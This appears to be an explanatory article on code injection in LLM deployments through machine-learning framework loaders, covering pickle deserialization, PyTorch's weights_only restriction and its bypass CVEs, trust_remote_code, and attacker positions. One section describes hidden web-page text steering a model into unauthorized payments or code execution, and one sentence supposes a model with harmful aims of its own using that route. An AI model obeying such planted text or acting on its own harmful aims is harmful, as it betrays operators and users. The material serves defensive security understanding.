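# Code injection through machine-learning framework APIs in LLM systems

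## What does it mean to inject code through a machine-learning framework?

Code injection is an attack that makes a program run instructions that the attacker supplied as data. *Code Injection*, a reference page from the web security organization OWASP, traces this old problem to careless handling of untrusted data. On the web, that data might be a form field or part of a link. In machine learning, it is often a model, a large file that someone downloads from a public site and opens with a library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras. These libraries are called frameworks, and the functions they offer to other programs are their APIs (application programming interfaces). Some framework APIs load a stored model, others carry out its arithmetic, and a few will, in certain settings, run code supplied by the file's author.

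An attacker who injects code through a machine-learning framework achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning they can run any code with the rights of the victim's process. On a machine that serves a large language model (LLM), those rights may well include access to users' conversations and to passwords for other systems. When the attacker does this over a network, it is usually called remote code execution (RCE).

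Attackers can exploit the practice of sharing models. Hugging Face, a hub where people publish and download models, has about 2.1 million of them, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Model hubs resemble the repositories programmers download ordinary software from, but *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) notes that users load a model through a framework and do not inspect it as source code. A model scanner looks for signs of malicious content in a model file before anyone loads it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared five hubs in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* and found documented scanning only at Hugging Face.

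OWASP separates code injection from command injection, in which the attacker makes existing code execute commands. The distinction is less clear for machine-learning models. A malicious model file may contain program text, or it may contain only the names of functions already installed on the victim's machine and arguments for them. Security researchers call such a function a gadget. Both kinds of file belong under code injection, because the attacker chooses the instructions that the victim's machine executes.

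### Attacks on the computer and attacks on the model

Prompt injection has a similar name to code injection but a different target. The attacker writes text, in a chat message or on a web page that the system will read, and the LLM follows it instead of its operator's instructions. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), describes prompt injection as manipulating the model's inputs during inference, while the model is answering. It defines code injection as putting malicious code into the model file that runs when somebody loads the file. That definition is a little narrow for LLM servers, where the attacker's instructions can also arrive in a configuration file or a network message, but the distinction from prompt injection still holds.

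Kiribuchi and colleagues list system compromise as a possible result of both prompt injection and code injection. An LLM with access to tools can carry out a harmful command that someone inserted into its prompt. Prompt injection, however, fails if the model does not follow the inserted text. Injected code does not depend on the model's response, because Python or the framework executes it, often before the model has produced any output. Safety training and prompt filters therefore have no effect on it.

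A backdoor in the weights changes what the model answers. The attacker plants examples in the training data, or alters the model directly, so that a particular trigger produces a response the attacker chose. A standard example is an image classifier that mislabels any picture with a white square in the corner. The computer running such a model still only computes an output, though a wrong one. Published threat lists use these terms inconsistently. In the comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues, MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists inserting a malicious payload under "Backdoor ML Model", while the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST has no counterpart to code injection.

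Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights as inert data. The weights are numbers with more digits than the model needs, so an attacker can overwrite the least significant digits with fragments of a malicious program with little effect on how the model works. Loading the weights does not run the program. Other code has to collect the fragments, reassemble them and run the result, and code injection is one way to add that code.

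A model file that carries injected code can still contain a good model, so someone who evaluates the model only by talking to it can't distinguish the file from a clean copy, whatever questions they ask.

### The parts of an LLM deployment

A deployed LLM consists of files and programs. Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the record of one LLM's upload, shows that a download can include numbered weight files, a configuration, several tokenizer files and a 331-line chat template.

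The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, grouped into tensors, which are arrays of any number of dimensions. They make up nearly all of the model's size. According to the *Architecture Overview* for vLLM, a program for serving models, a model with 405 billion weights takes up roughly 810 gigabytes. Many repositories now store weights in safetensors, a format that holds only tensors and their descriptions, with no function calls.

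A model's configuration, normally a file named `config.json`, describes its structure. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the file includes the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and its model type field determines which configuration class the loading library builds. A class is a unit of Python code, so a line of text in a data file affects which code the library uses. This is harmless as long as the choice is limited to classes that ship with the library.

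The tokenizer splits text into the numbered fragments (tokens) that the model reads, and programmers load it separately from the model. The chat template turns a conversation into a single text, with markers that show who wrote what. The template is a small program written in a template language, but many people who download an LLM do not realise this because it is stored with the configuration files.

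Some repositories include their own Python files. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the `trust_remote_code` setting is meant to control whether those files may run. It is off by default, and Hugging Face advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. When it is on, the repository's code runs with full system privileges as the library sets up the model, according to Siddiq and colleagues.

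The Transformers library hides most of this behind a single call to `from_pretrained`, which fetches the weights and configuration and assembles the model. Hugging Face's *Loading models* says the library loads safetensors files in preference to other formats when the repository offers them. The traditional format for PyTorch weights was pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects.

To serve many users, an operator adds an inference engine, which is server software that loads the LLM and answers requests. vLLM, a widely used inference engine, splits this work among several processes. An API server receives requests over the web, tokenizes the text and loads any images. An engine core schedules the requests. Each graphics processor (GPU) has its own worker process, which loads weights and does the computation. A typical vLLM deployment on one machine with four GPUs has six processes,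 and one that runs four copies of a model across eight GPUs has 17. These processes constantly exchange messages, and the API server and engine core do so through network-style sockets. A message between two parts of the same server is therefore another place where outside data might be run as code.

The application that people use is built around the engine. It may search a company's documents, query a database or call other services, and it holds the credentials for doing so.

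### Why loading a model rebuilds a program

Serialization converts objects in memory into bytes so that a program can store them in a file or send them over a network. Deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. This is simple for a table of numbers but harder for a Python object, which belongs to a class and may refer to functions, because a faithful copy needs those too. Pickle handles this by allowing the stored bytes to specify functions that Python calls during loading.

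TensorFlow models can also carry code, though through a different mechanism, and TensorFlow's developers say that the models are programs. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023) explains that in graph mode, TensorFlow adds operations to a computational graph instead of executing them as the programmer writes them. The graph is a model stored as a network of operations, which TensorFlow executes later and can run outside Python. An operation that is saved in the model file and runs again wherever someone uses the model is a persistent API. Other operations work only in the programmer's own session and are never saved to the file.

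File formats that can carry a program exist mostly because researchers wanted to share programs. Siddiq and colleagues describe how early neural networks used standard layers, so a configuration file could specify a network completely. Then researchers began to invent parts that no existing configuration could express. Someone who devises a new positional encoding (how a model keeps track of word order) has to publish the Python code that applies it along with the weights, or every user must rebuild the design by hand. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, an LLM whose repository contains a Python file that defines a new configuration class. The sample code for loading the model enables `trust_remote_code`.

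The frameworks' own documents fit this account. Keras's Lambda layer wraps an arbitrary Python expression, and the Keras documentation, as quoted by HiddenLayer, recommends it for simple operations or "quick experimentation". In Hugging Face's *Philosophy*, the maintainers of Transformers promise models that are "easy to hack". Their list of users starts with researchers and educators who explore or extend architectures, and also includes engineers who want a pretrained model that simply works. These engineers get the same loader as the researchers, although they have little use for one that accepts new code.

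The technical need for Python files in a model repository is also smaller than it may seem from the DeepSeek example. It is greatest in the first weeks or months after an architecture is released. Once a library's maintainers have written a class for the architecture, the model type in the configuration can point to that class, and the repository no longer needs Python files. The users who most want the newest models are therefore the most likely to run a stranger's code.

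### What a model file can contain

Digregorio and colleagues classify model formats in two ways, both of which affect what an attacker can do with a file. One is by how the file represents the model. A code-based format, such as pickle, serializes the program's objects directly. A data-based format describes the model in a declarative language such as JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values, and the framework builds what the description specifies.

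The other line concerns completeness. A self-contained file holds everything that the framework needs to restore the model with one call. A weights-only file holds the numbers, and the user has to get the model's architecture from somewhere else. The two lines cross, so each combination exists:

| | Self-contained | Weights only |
|---|---|---|
| **Code-based** | A complete PyTorch model in a pickle file | PyTorch parameters in a pickle file, opened with the `weights_only` setting on |
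| **Data-based** | A `.keras` archive, with the architecture in JSON | A TensorFlow training checkpoint |

The complete pickled model is the obvious danger, since raw pickle doesn't limit what a stream may call. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting keeps the pickle format but allows only tensors and a few basic types, and blocks all other imports during loading. This is an allowlist, because anything not listed is blocked. A denylist blocks only what is listed, so it lets through any danger nobody thought to list.

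The table doesn't rank formats by danger, because some data-based formats can also execute code. A `.keras` archive is data-based as long as it describes standard layers. Digregorio and colleagues point out that it becomes a hybrid of data and executable code when it includes a Lambda layer with embedded Python and the user has turned off the loader's safe mode. They also class TensorFlow's SavedModel, a data-based format for computational graphs, with the formats that permit arbitrary code execution by design.

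Weights-only files contain no code, but the model cannot run without an architecture, and Digregorio and colleagues observe that this shifts the question of trust to whoever supplies it. For an LLM in safetensors, the supplier is usually the Transformers library or the inference engine. For a new architecture, it may be the same repository that supplied the weights, in which case the safe weight file gives the user very little protection. PyTorch's *Security Policy* recommends that authors distribute weights and Python code independently, and that users check where the code came from and who wrote it.

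### Feature or vulnerability

Opinions differ on whether any of this is a security flaw. Kiribuchi and colleagues consider the ability to embed code in these formats an intentional feature that attackers misuse, not a vulnerability in itself. PyTorch's maintainers take a similar position. They tell users never to load an untrusted file with the `weights_only` setting off, and they state that the risks described in their guidance on secure use do not count as vulnerabilities of PyTorch.

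That position affects the public record. A reported flaw that qualifies normally receives a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, and a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The flaw that Digregorio and colleagues found in how Keras checked the configuration inside a model file became CVE-2025-1550, with a score of 7.3. It undermined the safe mode that Keras had promised. Pickle has no such promised protection, so an ordinary malicious pickle file can give an attacker the same control of the machine without exploiting a flaw or having a CVE. An operator who installs every security update immediately is still exposed to it.

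## Who can attack an LLM deployment this way, and from where?

An attacker's chance of injecting code into an LLM deployment depends mostly on which of its inputs they can write. They might publish a file the operator loads, send requests to the public service, connect to the ports the servers use to communicate with each other, or write text that the model reads and other software later acts on. These routes require different access and reach different processes on the operator's machines.

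A hypothetical company downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are publicly available, from a public hub. The model is too large for one machine, so an inference engine splits it across two machines with four GPUs each. Customers sign up and send messages to a public chat API. An application behind the API looks up their orders in a database. When a question needs arithmetic, the application has the model write a short Python program and then runs it. The company's machines also store a token for the hub, a key for its cloud account and the database login.

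A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The company has at least five:

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Who might write it | What the company assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub to GPU machines | Weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template, Python files | A publisher | The publisher is honest, or the loader refuses code |
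| Package index to GPU machines | The framework, the engine and the libraries they need | A publisher | Each package is what its name suggests |
| Internet to API server | Messages, settings, images | A client | The server treats every field as data |
| One GPU machine to the other | Messages between the engine's processes | Anyone who can reach the internal ports | Only the engine's own processes can connect |
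| Model output to the application | Python programs | Anyone whose text the model reads | The programs do only arithmetic |

An attacker succeeds when one of the assumptions in the last column is false.

### Publishers of models and packages

Someone who publishes a model file can attack a company from outside its network. In the threat model of Digregorio and colleagues, the attacker can create, alter and distribute model files, but has no prior access to the victim's system and no influence over its software or the settings used to load the model. The attacker can upload the file to a trusted site, disguised as a legitimate model, or send it directly by email or cloud storage. The victim then loads it with an ordinary framework function.

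This attacker can't change the company's settings, so if the company loads PyTorch files with `weights_only` on, the attacker has to find a flaw in that protection. If an engineer turns the setting off to load a file that otherwise fails, the attacker no longer needs such a flaw.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) assumes a narrower attacker, an untrusted contributor who uploads pickle-based models to a public hub. This attacker also has no privileges on the victim's system, and the file must get past existing model scanners. The code runs when the victim loads the model for inference, fine-tuning or evaluation.

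A malicious model can attack the company during evaluation, before anything is deployed. An engineer who tries six candidate models on a laptop loads six strangers' files on a machine that may hold source code and cloud credentials. The damage depends partly on where the models are loaded. The model hub Kaggle relies mainly on the isolation of its cloud notebooks, according to Digregorio and colleagues, so code from a malicious model loaded there should reach the notebook but not the user's own computer.

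In both threat models, the victim loads a file from an outsider, but the outsider may look like someone the victim already trusts. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of its list of the ten most critical risks for LLM applications, describes attackers who take over a supplier's account or create one that resembles it. In one scenario, after the open LLM WizardLM is removed, an attacker publishes a fake version that has the same name but contains malware. Attackers can also target the services that merge models or convert them between formats, so the original author may have done nothing wrong. OWASP warns that published models currently have no strong assurance of origin. The model card, where the publisher describes the model, doesn't provide one.

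A publisher can also attack through software packages. OWASP cites an attack on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, that tricked model developers into downloading a compromised PyTorch dependency. The company might choose a harmless safetensors model from a reputable laboratory and still install malware with the program that loads it.

The operator may also keep loading files after the service has started. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, and OWASP notes that vLLM can apply downloaded adapters to a deployed model. The operator would need to check the source and format of each adapter as carefully as those of the original model.

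On the company's GPU machines, code that arrives with a model or package could read the hub token and the cloud key, use the GPUs and, once the service is running, copy customers' conversations. An attacker has little reason to steal the downloaded weights, which are public, but may want a version that the company has fine-tuned on private data. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of threats to LLM systems, that models memorize training data and may reproduce proprietary material used in fine-tuning. Someone who steals the fine-tuned weights may therefore get some of the private data too.

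### Clients of the public API

A client, which in the example is anyone who signs up, can only send requests and read the replies. But clients control more than the text of a message, because a request also contains settings, such as the maximum length of the reply, and may include images or other structured data. The server has to parse all of this before it passes any input to the model.

A client can inject code only if the software that parses its request has a flaw, or if the operator has enabled a feature that treats part of the request as instructions. The flaw may be in a library the operator has never heard of, several layers below the engine it chose. Moia and colleagues mention improper input validation in web API tools as a possible route to remote code execution.

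Anyone on the internet can attempt the attack if the vulnerable code runs before the server checks the client's login. If the code runs after that check, the attacker needs an account, which may require only an email address but gives the company something to trace and block.

What the attacker gains depends on which process handles the malicious field. In vLLM, code injected through an image would run in the API server, where it could read other customers' messages as they arrive and any keys available to that process. It could also try to connect to the engine's internal ports, which the client couldn't reach from outside.

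All the company's customers share one running model. Moia and colleagues warn that sharing can lead to unintended data leaks unless the operator takes precautions, and suggest isolated instances can be safer but may cost more. With a separate server for each customer, a customer who took over one server would not automatically see everyone else's conversations, but few companies will buy that many GPUs for a chat service.

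### Anyone who can reach the internal ports

Engineers often design the channels between an engine's processes for speed, on the assumption that nothing else will connect. A receiving process may accept a connection without a password and deserialize whatever arrives. An attacker who can connect can do the same harm with a message as with a malicious model file, and the operator doesn't have to download anything.

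This attacker needs a network path to the port and a receiver that handles messages unsafely. They may reach the port from another compromised machine on the same network, such as a forgotten test server or an employee's laptop. In a shared cluster, the attack may come from another team or customer. If a mistaken firewall rule exposes the port to the internet, the attacker doesn't need access to a machine inside the company.

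OWASP gives the example of ShadowRay, an attack on Ray, a framework many vendors use to manage AI infrastructure. Attackers are believed to have exploited five vulnerabilities, which affected many servers.

A successful attacker on the company's network would gain control of a process that works directly with the weights and GPUs. The second machine runs the same software and accepts the same messages, so the same attack will probably work there too. The attacker could use or sell the GPU time, and could look for credentials to other systems, including the customer database. Software that manages a larger cluster can usually start jobs on many machines, so gaining access to it is more valuable.

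### Authors of text that the model reads

Some attackers can get text to the model without connecting to the company's machines, by writing a web page, document or email that the system later passes to the model. This is prompt injection, and it leads to code injection only if other software executes the model's output. In the example, that software is the application that runs Python programs for arithmetic.

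*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that an outsider can attack. An orchestrating program sends the model the user's prompt and a list of available tools. The model, which may consult outside documents, replies with a plan for using the tools. The program executes those tools, adds their results to a new prompt and requests a final answer. An outsider's text can enter through the documents or the tool results, and it becomes an action when the program executes the model's plan.

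Zhang and colleagues give the example of a product-review page with hidden text telling the model that the user has approved a payment to the page's creator. If the model has a payment tool and follows the text, the attacker gets money. If it has an unrestricted Python interpreter instead, the same method could let the attacker run arbitrary code.

An attack works only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model follows it, and the application runs the output with enough freedom to do harm. The model won't comply every time, but a web page containing the text can stay online for months and reach many systems, and the attacker may need only one of them to comply. The company running the application has most control over the last condition, because it decides what the model's Python programs may access.

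A customer can attempt the same attack by typing instructions into the chat. The customer is also a client, but this attack depends on how the model responds to the instructions rather than on a flaw in how the server parses requests. In principle, a model with harmful aims of its own could use the same route without instructions from an outsider.

In the example, the injected code would run inside the application, which holds the database login. It may not be able to reach the GPU machines unless the company runs the Python programs there or lets the application connect to the engine's internal ports.

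### Renting a model or hosting one

If the company stops using its own GPU machines and instead sends its prompts to a frontier model through a vendor's API, it receives only text. The weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template stay on the vendor's machines, so the company loads no model file that a malicious publisher could supply. The vendor is also unlikely to be using a stranger's model file, because it has usually trained the model itself.

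The company is still somewhat exposed to publishers, because it installs a client library and other packages to call the API. The vendor becomes responsible for the engine's request parsing and internal ports, but the company's own web application can still have flaws. The risk from text authors barely changes, because the application runs the same Python programs as before and its process has the same database login.

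The customer's security also depends on how well the vendor protects its own systems. Moia and colleagues recall that problems with ChatGPT's open-source dependencies leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details. They describe a leak rather than code injection, but the incident shows that a flaw in a vendor's libraries can affect customers who have never seen those libraries.

A company that hosts an open-weight model itself is exposed to all four attacker positions, because it chooses the model file, operates the server that parses requests, connects the GPU machines and decides what happens to the output. It can reduce this work by paying a cloud provider to load and serve the model. The provider is then exposed to attack by the model's publisher, and if it lets customers choose any repository, it runs files that neither it nor the customer wrote.

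### How the published threat lists classify these attackers

Code injection doesn't have an entry of its own in OWASP's list for LLM applications. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company, gives the changes in rank. The four positions fit the two editions roughly as follows:

| Attacker | Closest OWASP entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
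|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Supply Chain | 3 | 4 |
| Client who exploits a parsing flaw | Supply Chain, if the flaw is in a third-party component | 3 | 4 |
| Someone who reaches the internal ports | Supply Chain, where OWASP places ShadowRay | 3 | 4 |
| Author of text | Prompt Injection, for the text | 1 | 1 |
| | Improper Output Handling, for running the output unchecked | 5 | 10 |
| | Excessive Agency, for giving the model too much power | 6 | 3 |

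The lower ranks are weak evidence that attacks through models or their output have become less dangerous. According to Invicti, OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a practitioner vote and one-quarter on incident data, and Improper Output Handling fell because other risks became more urgent. The incident data came from public vulnerability databases, which probably undercount malicious pickle files because these need no CVE.

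OWASP also published a list for agentic applications in December 2025. Invicti explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. Both lists apply to the company's chat service because it lets the model's output run as code.

Classifying attacks by the underlying software weakness groups them differently. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's 2025 risks to CWE, a public catalogue of such weaknesses. It assigns Prompt Injection the CWE class for code injection, Improper Output Handling the class for deserializing untrusted data, and Supply Chain the classes for including untrusted functionality and for downloading code without an integrity check. Loading a single malicious pickle file can involve all of these weaknesses, so a defender who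 searches only under Supply Chain could miss the class that best describes how the file works.

Zhang and colleagues use 14 threat categories. One of them, live model poisoning, includes a compromised update process, tampering with the runtime environment, and a compromised model repository or registry. This category covers part of what a publisher can do. However, they exclude vulnerabilities rooted in traditional software engineering, which leaves out most attacks by clients and through internal ports.

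Moia and colleagues relate threats to the kind of system an operator has built. They describe each system by its stage, its use case and seven design choices, including where it runs, which libraries it uses and what resources the model can access. In their scheme, a plain chatbot may consult a database but has no tools. Letting the model's Python programs run therefore makes the company's service an integrated application or an agent, which has a different set of threats. None of the seven choices covers where the model file came from or who can reach the internal ports, so the company would have to add both questions to its own assessment.

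## How can loading a file of model weights run code?

A PyTorch weight file in the traditional pickle format contains a short program as well as the weights. Python runs this program when loading the file to rebuild the saved objects, and whoever wrote the file chooses which functions the program calls.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Liu and colleagues describe pickle as a small virtual machine that executes its own instructions. It keeps its working values on a stack, where the last value added (pushed) is the first one removed (popped). Each instruction starts with a one-byte code called an opcode.

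Most opcodes only push a number or a piece of text, or collect values into a list or dictionary. GLOBAL and REDUCE matter most for security. GLOBAL reads the names of a Python module and an object inside it, such as a function or class, and pushes that object. REDUCE pops a group of arguments, calls the function underneath them and replaces that function with the result.

A harmless example is an ordered dictionary, a Python table of names and values that keeps its entries in order. Suppose a program saves one with two entries, "layers" with the value 2 and "heads" with the value 8. Leaving out some instructions that only number objects for reuse, the loader does this:

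| Opcode | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO | Reads the version of the pickle format | Empty |
| GLOBAL | Reads the names `collections` and `OrderedDict`, and pushes that class | The class |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Pushes an empty group of arguments | The class, no arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls the class with those arguments | An empty ordered dictionary |
| MARK | Marks this place in the stack | The dictionary, a mark |
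| BINUNICODE, BININT1 | Pushes "layers", then 2 | The dictionary, the mark, "layers", 2 |
| BINUNICODE, BININT1 | Pushes "heads", then 8 | The same, with "heads", 8 on top |
| SETITEMS | Stores everything above the mark in the dictionary, in pairs | The filled dictionary |
| STOP | Returns the top value to the program | Empty |

This stream builds an ordered dictionary only because of the two names that GLOBAL reads. If the file named another module and function, ordinary pickle would import that module, and REDUCE would call that function with whatever arguments the file supplied. The loader has no list of acceptable functions and doesn't check the arguments, so it would run a call that deletes a directory just as it runs one that builds part of a model.

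All these calls happen before the loader returns anything. If a program checks afterwards that the result is a dictionary of tensors, any malicious call has already run, and the check may still pass because loading the file can still produce a valid dictionary.

The stream usually contains a function's name but not its code, which is inconvenient for honest users too. If a researcher pickles a complete model built from a custom class, a colleague can't load it without a copy of that class.

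### Why PyTorch chose pickle

Liu and colleagues say that PyTorch adopted pickle as its official format in 2018, and that this effectively made pickle the industry standard. They attribute pickle's appeal to its compact files and its ability to restore complex objects, including their methods. Developers knew about the security risk and accepted it for these benefits.

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the project's guide to saving and loading, shows why pickle is convenient. `torch.save` and `torch.load` work on a single tensor, a dictionary of tensors or a custom data structure, as long as pickle can handle it. Someone who interrupts a training run can save the weights, the optimizer's state and the step count in one file without designing a format for it.

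PyTorch also preserves relationships between tensors, which a plain list of numbers would lose. In one of the guide's examples, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and another is a view of every second number. After both are saved and reloaded, doubling the values in the view also changes the original tensor, because the two still share memory.

PyTorch stores each tensor's underlying numbers separately from its description. Since version 1.6.0, `torch.save` has by default produced an uncompressed ZIP archive, with the numbers in a folder called `data/` and the pickle stream in a file called `data.pkl`. In an LLM's weight file, `data.pkl` is a tiny fraction of the total size, but it is the part that can call functions.

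When a program calls `torch.load` on such an archive, PyTorch opens `data.pkl` and executes the stream of opcodes in it. When the stream refers to a block of numbers, PyTorch reads that block from `data/`. The stream then calls one of PyTorch's own rebuilding functions, which combines the numbers with a shape and a data type to make a tensor. If the restriction described below is turned off, `torch.load` passes the stream to Python's ordinary pickle loader. Liu and colleagues traced this route in the source code, one of 22 they found across five machine-learning libraries.

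Harmless weight files therefore call functions too. PyTorch couldn't read its own files if it banned REDUCE, so to make the format safe it has to restrict which calls are allowed.

PyTorch's guide recommends saving a state dict, an ordered dictionary of a model's parameters and related tensors, instead of the whole model. The guide gives compatibility as the reason, but saving state dicts also made a security measure practical, because loading one requires far fewer functions than loading an arbitrary Python object.

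### What `weights_only` permits

PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced the restriction because Python's pickle loader can execute arbitrary code. The option limited files to tensors and a few basic types, and was off by default.

PyTorch has a separate loader for this, a restricted unpickler modelled on Python's own. In version 2.6.0, its code is in *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, which is 553 lines long. It processes the same kind of stream as Python's unpickler, with extra checks at the risky instructions.

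At GLOBAL, the restricted unpickler looks up the full name in an allowlist instead of importing it, and stops with an error if the name is missing. The list includes `collections.OrderedDict`, so the ordered dictionary in the example loads normally. It also includes a dozen functions for rebuilding tensors. At REDUCE, the unpickler checks the function against the allowlist again before calling it. Other checks limit which objects a stream can create or modify, and loading stops at any unknown opcode.

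Liu and colleagues consider a single stable allowlist impractical for a general model scanner, because frameworks need different functions and keep adding new ones. PyTorch avoids most of that problem by designing its allowlist only for state dicts of plain tensors, so files with anything more unusual may fail to load.

Users can add functions and classes to the allowlist. The file can then call those functions with arguments its author chose, so a careless addition may expose a gadget. PyTorch blocks anything from four system-related modules, even if a user tries to allow it, but lets users decide what else to allow.

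PyTorch also provides a function that lists the names in a file that are not yet on the allowlist, without loading the file. The list helps an engineer decide what to allow, but it can miss types that the stream constructs during loading. According to the documentation, NumPy data types, for example, can cause an error even after the engineer has allowed every name on the list.

### When it became the default

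In November 2024 the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the setting would be on by default, first in the development builds and then from version 2.6. PyTorch had been warning users of the change since version 2.4. According to the announcement, an intern at ByteDance had recently attacked training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code-execution exploits into model checkpoints (saved copies of a model). An attacker inside an organisation could exploit the same weakness as a stranger who uploads files to a model hub.

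Version 2.6 came out on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*. In its release post, PyTorch called the new default "an important security improvement measure" and warned that it broke backward compatibility. State dicts of plain tensors should load as before. Complete pickled models now fail to load, and some files with NumPy arrays or customized tensors need additions to the allowlist.

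The default restriction doesn't apply if a program supplies its own pickle module to `torch.load`, and a program that turns `weights_only` off still gets ordinary pickle. An administrator who can't edit the program can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which turns the restriction on for every call to `torch.load`.

When a file fails to load, the error message lists two ways to get past the protection. Users can run the command again with `weights_only` off, which "will likely succeed" but may allow arbitrary code execution, or they can allow the particular function that caused the error. The message includes a warning to do either only if they trust the source. The PyTorch guide itself recommends turning the restriction off for old checkpoints that contain a complete model. That is reasonable for a company's own archive, but it would be dangerous for a stranger's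 file that produces the same error.

### The bypass in CVE-2025-32434

Before the default changed, careful users turned on `weights_only` themselves, but this did not fully protect them. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), a copy of PyTorch's advisory in a public database, describes security researcher Ji'an Zhou's finding that loading a model with the restriction on could still lead to remote code execution. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected every PyTorch version before 2.6.0. The advisory rates it critical, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a score of 9.3 out of 10.

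In the advisory, Zhou mainly describes the mistaken assumption that loading with `weights_only` on was safe. PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe, and users relied on the setting because they knew that loading with it off was dangerous.

The advisory doesn't explain the mechanism. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a summary of a later talk by Zhou and a colleague named Song at the Black Hat security conference, attributes the failure to how the loader handled TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program for PyTorch's own engine. When `torch.load` received a TorchScript file, it passed the file to that engine, and `weights_only` did not restrict what happened there. The file never reached the allowlist check, so even a perfect allowlist would not have stopped the attack.

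According to the summary, the researchers also confirmed remote code execution against vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Users of either could therefore have been exposed without calling `torch.load` themselves.

PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0 by stopping `torch.load` from taking the TorchScript route when `weights_only` is on. It published the advisory on 18 April 2025, eleven weeks after the release. Users who had already upgraded were protected from this attack before the public learned of it, but those still on 2.5.1 were vulnerable even if they had followed the advice to turn `weights_only` on.

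### Later flaws in the loaders

In January 2026, PyTorch disclosed CVE-2026-24747, a flaw in the restricted unpickler itself. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), a malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and potentially lead to arbitrary code execution. The advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8, and it too credits Ji'an Zhou.

The unpickler had failed to check two things. One was the type of object that SETITEM and SETITEMS modify. These instructions store values in a dictionary, as in the last steps of the example, but a malicious stream could apply them to an object of another type. In the 2.6.0 source, PyTorch checks that the instructions for extending a list act on a list, but has no equivalent check for the dictionary instructions.

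The other missing check was whether a block of numbers had as many elements in the archive as the stream declared. If a program treats a block as larger than it is, it may read or write beyond the end and damage unrelated data in memory. An attacker who can control that damage may be able to redirect the program, though this usually takes more work than naming a function in an ordinary pickle file.

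PyTorch fixed both problems in version 2.10.0. Three days after disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). That is too soon to say much about later attacks.

The 9.3 and 8.8 ratings are not a good measure of which flaw was worse, because they use different versions of the CVSS scoring system and treat user action differently. Both attacks require a person or program to load a malicious file, but the 2026 rating counts this as a required user action, while the 2025 rating lists none.

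PyTorch had already become more cautious in October 2025, when it added a list of limitations to its documentation. The guide now says that `weights_only` narrows the opportunities for remote code execution but doesn't prevent denial of service, such as a file that crashes the program, and that memory corruption may still be possible. Even if loading succeeds, the resulting tensors may be dangerous to later code. In one of the guide's examples, a program uses a malicious file to build a sparse tensor, which stores selected values along with their positions. If the program doesn't check the positions, it may write outside the tensor's memory.

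DepScope, which collects known bugs in software packages, listed 43 for PyTorch at the end of August 2026, and none in the restricted unpickler was later than CVE-2026-24747. Researchers may have found others that are not yet public.

The list does include an open problem in a related loader, `torch.export.load`, which opens the `.pt2` files PyTorch uses for exported models. ez-lbz (2026), in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, reported that this function can fall back to unrestricted pickle and gives the caller no setting to forbid it. A program could therefore still be using unrestricted pickle even after an engineer has checked every use of `torch.load`.

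OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) rates the severity of the `.pt2` problem, CVE-2026-4538, at 7.8, while OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) rates it at 1.9 under a different version of CVSS. Both describe an attack that requires local access. This may understate the risk for companies that download models, because a publisher can supply a malicious file without logging in to the machine. PYSEC-2026-139 states that PyTorch had not responded to the report.

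### What weights-only loading leaves open

`weights_only` is still useful despite these flaws. If PyTorch is up to date, a malicious publisher has to find a new flaw or a user who turns the protection off, and the setting causes very little inconvenience for most users of ordinary state dicts.

The `weights_only` setting applies only to the file that `torch.load` opens, though, and a state dict can't run by itself. In PyTorch's example, the user defines a model class, creates an empty model from it and copies in the loaded tensors. If that class comes from the same repository as the weights, `weights_only` doesn't restrict its code.

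The protection also depends on which version of PyTorch is actually installed:

| PyTorch version | Restriction on by default? | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 and earlier | No | Vulnerable | Vulnerable, where the setting exists |
| 2.6.0 up to, but not including, 2.10.0 | Yes | Fixed | Vulnerable |
| 2.10.0 and later | Yes | Fixed | Fixed |

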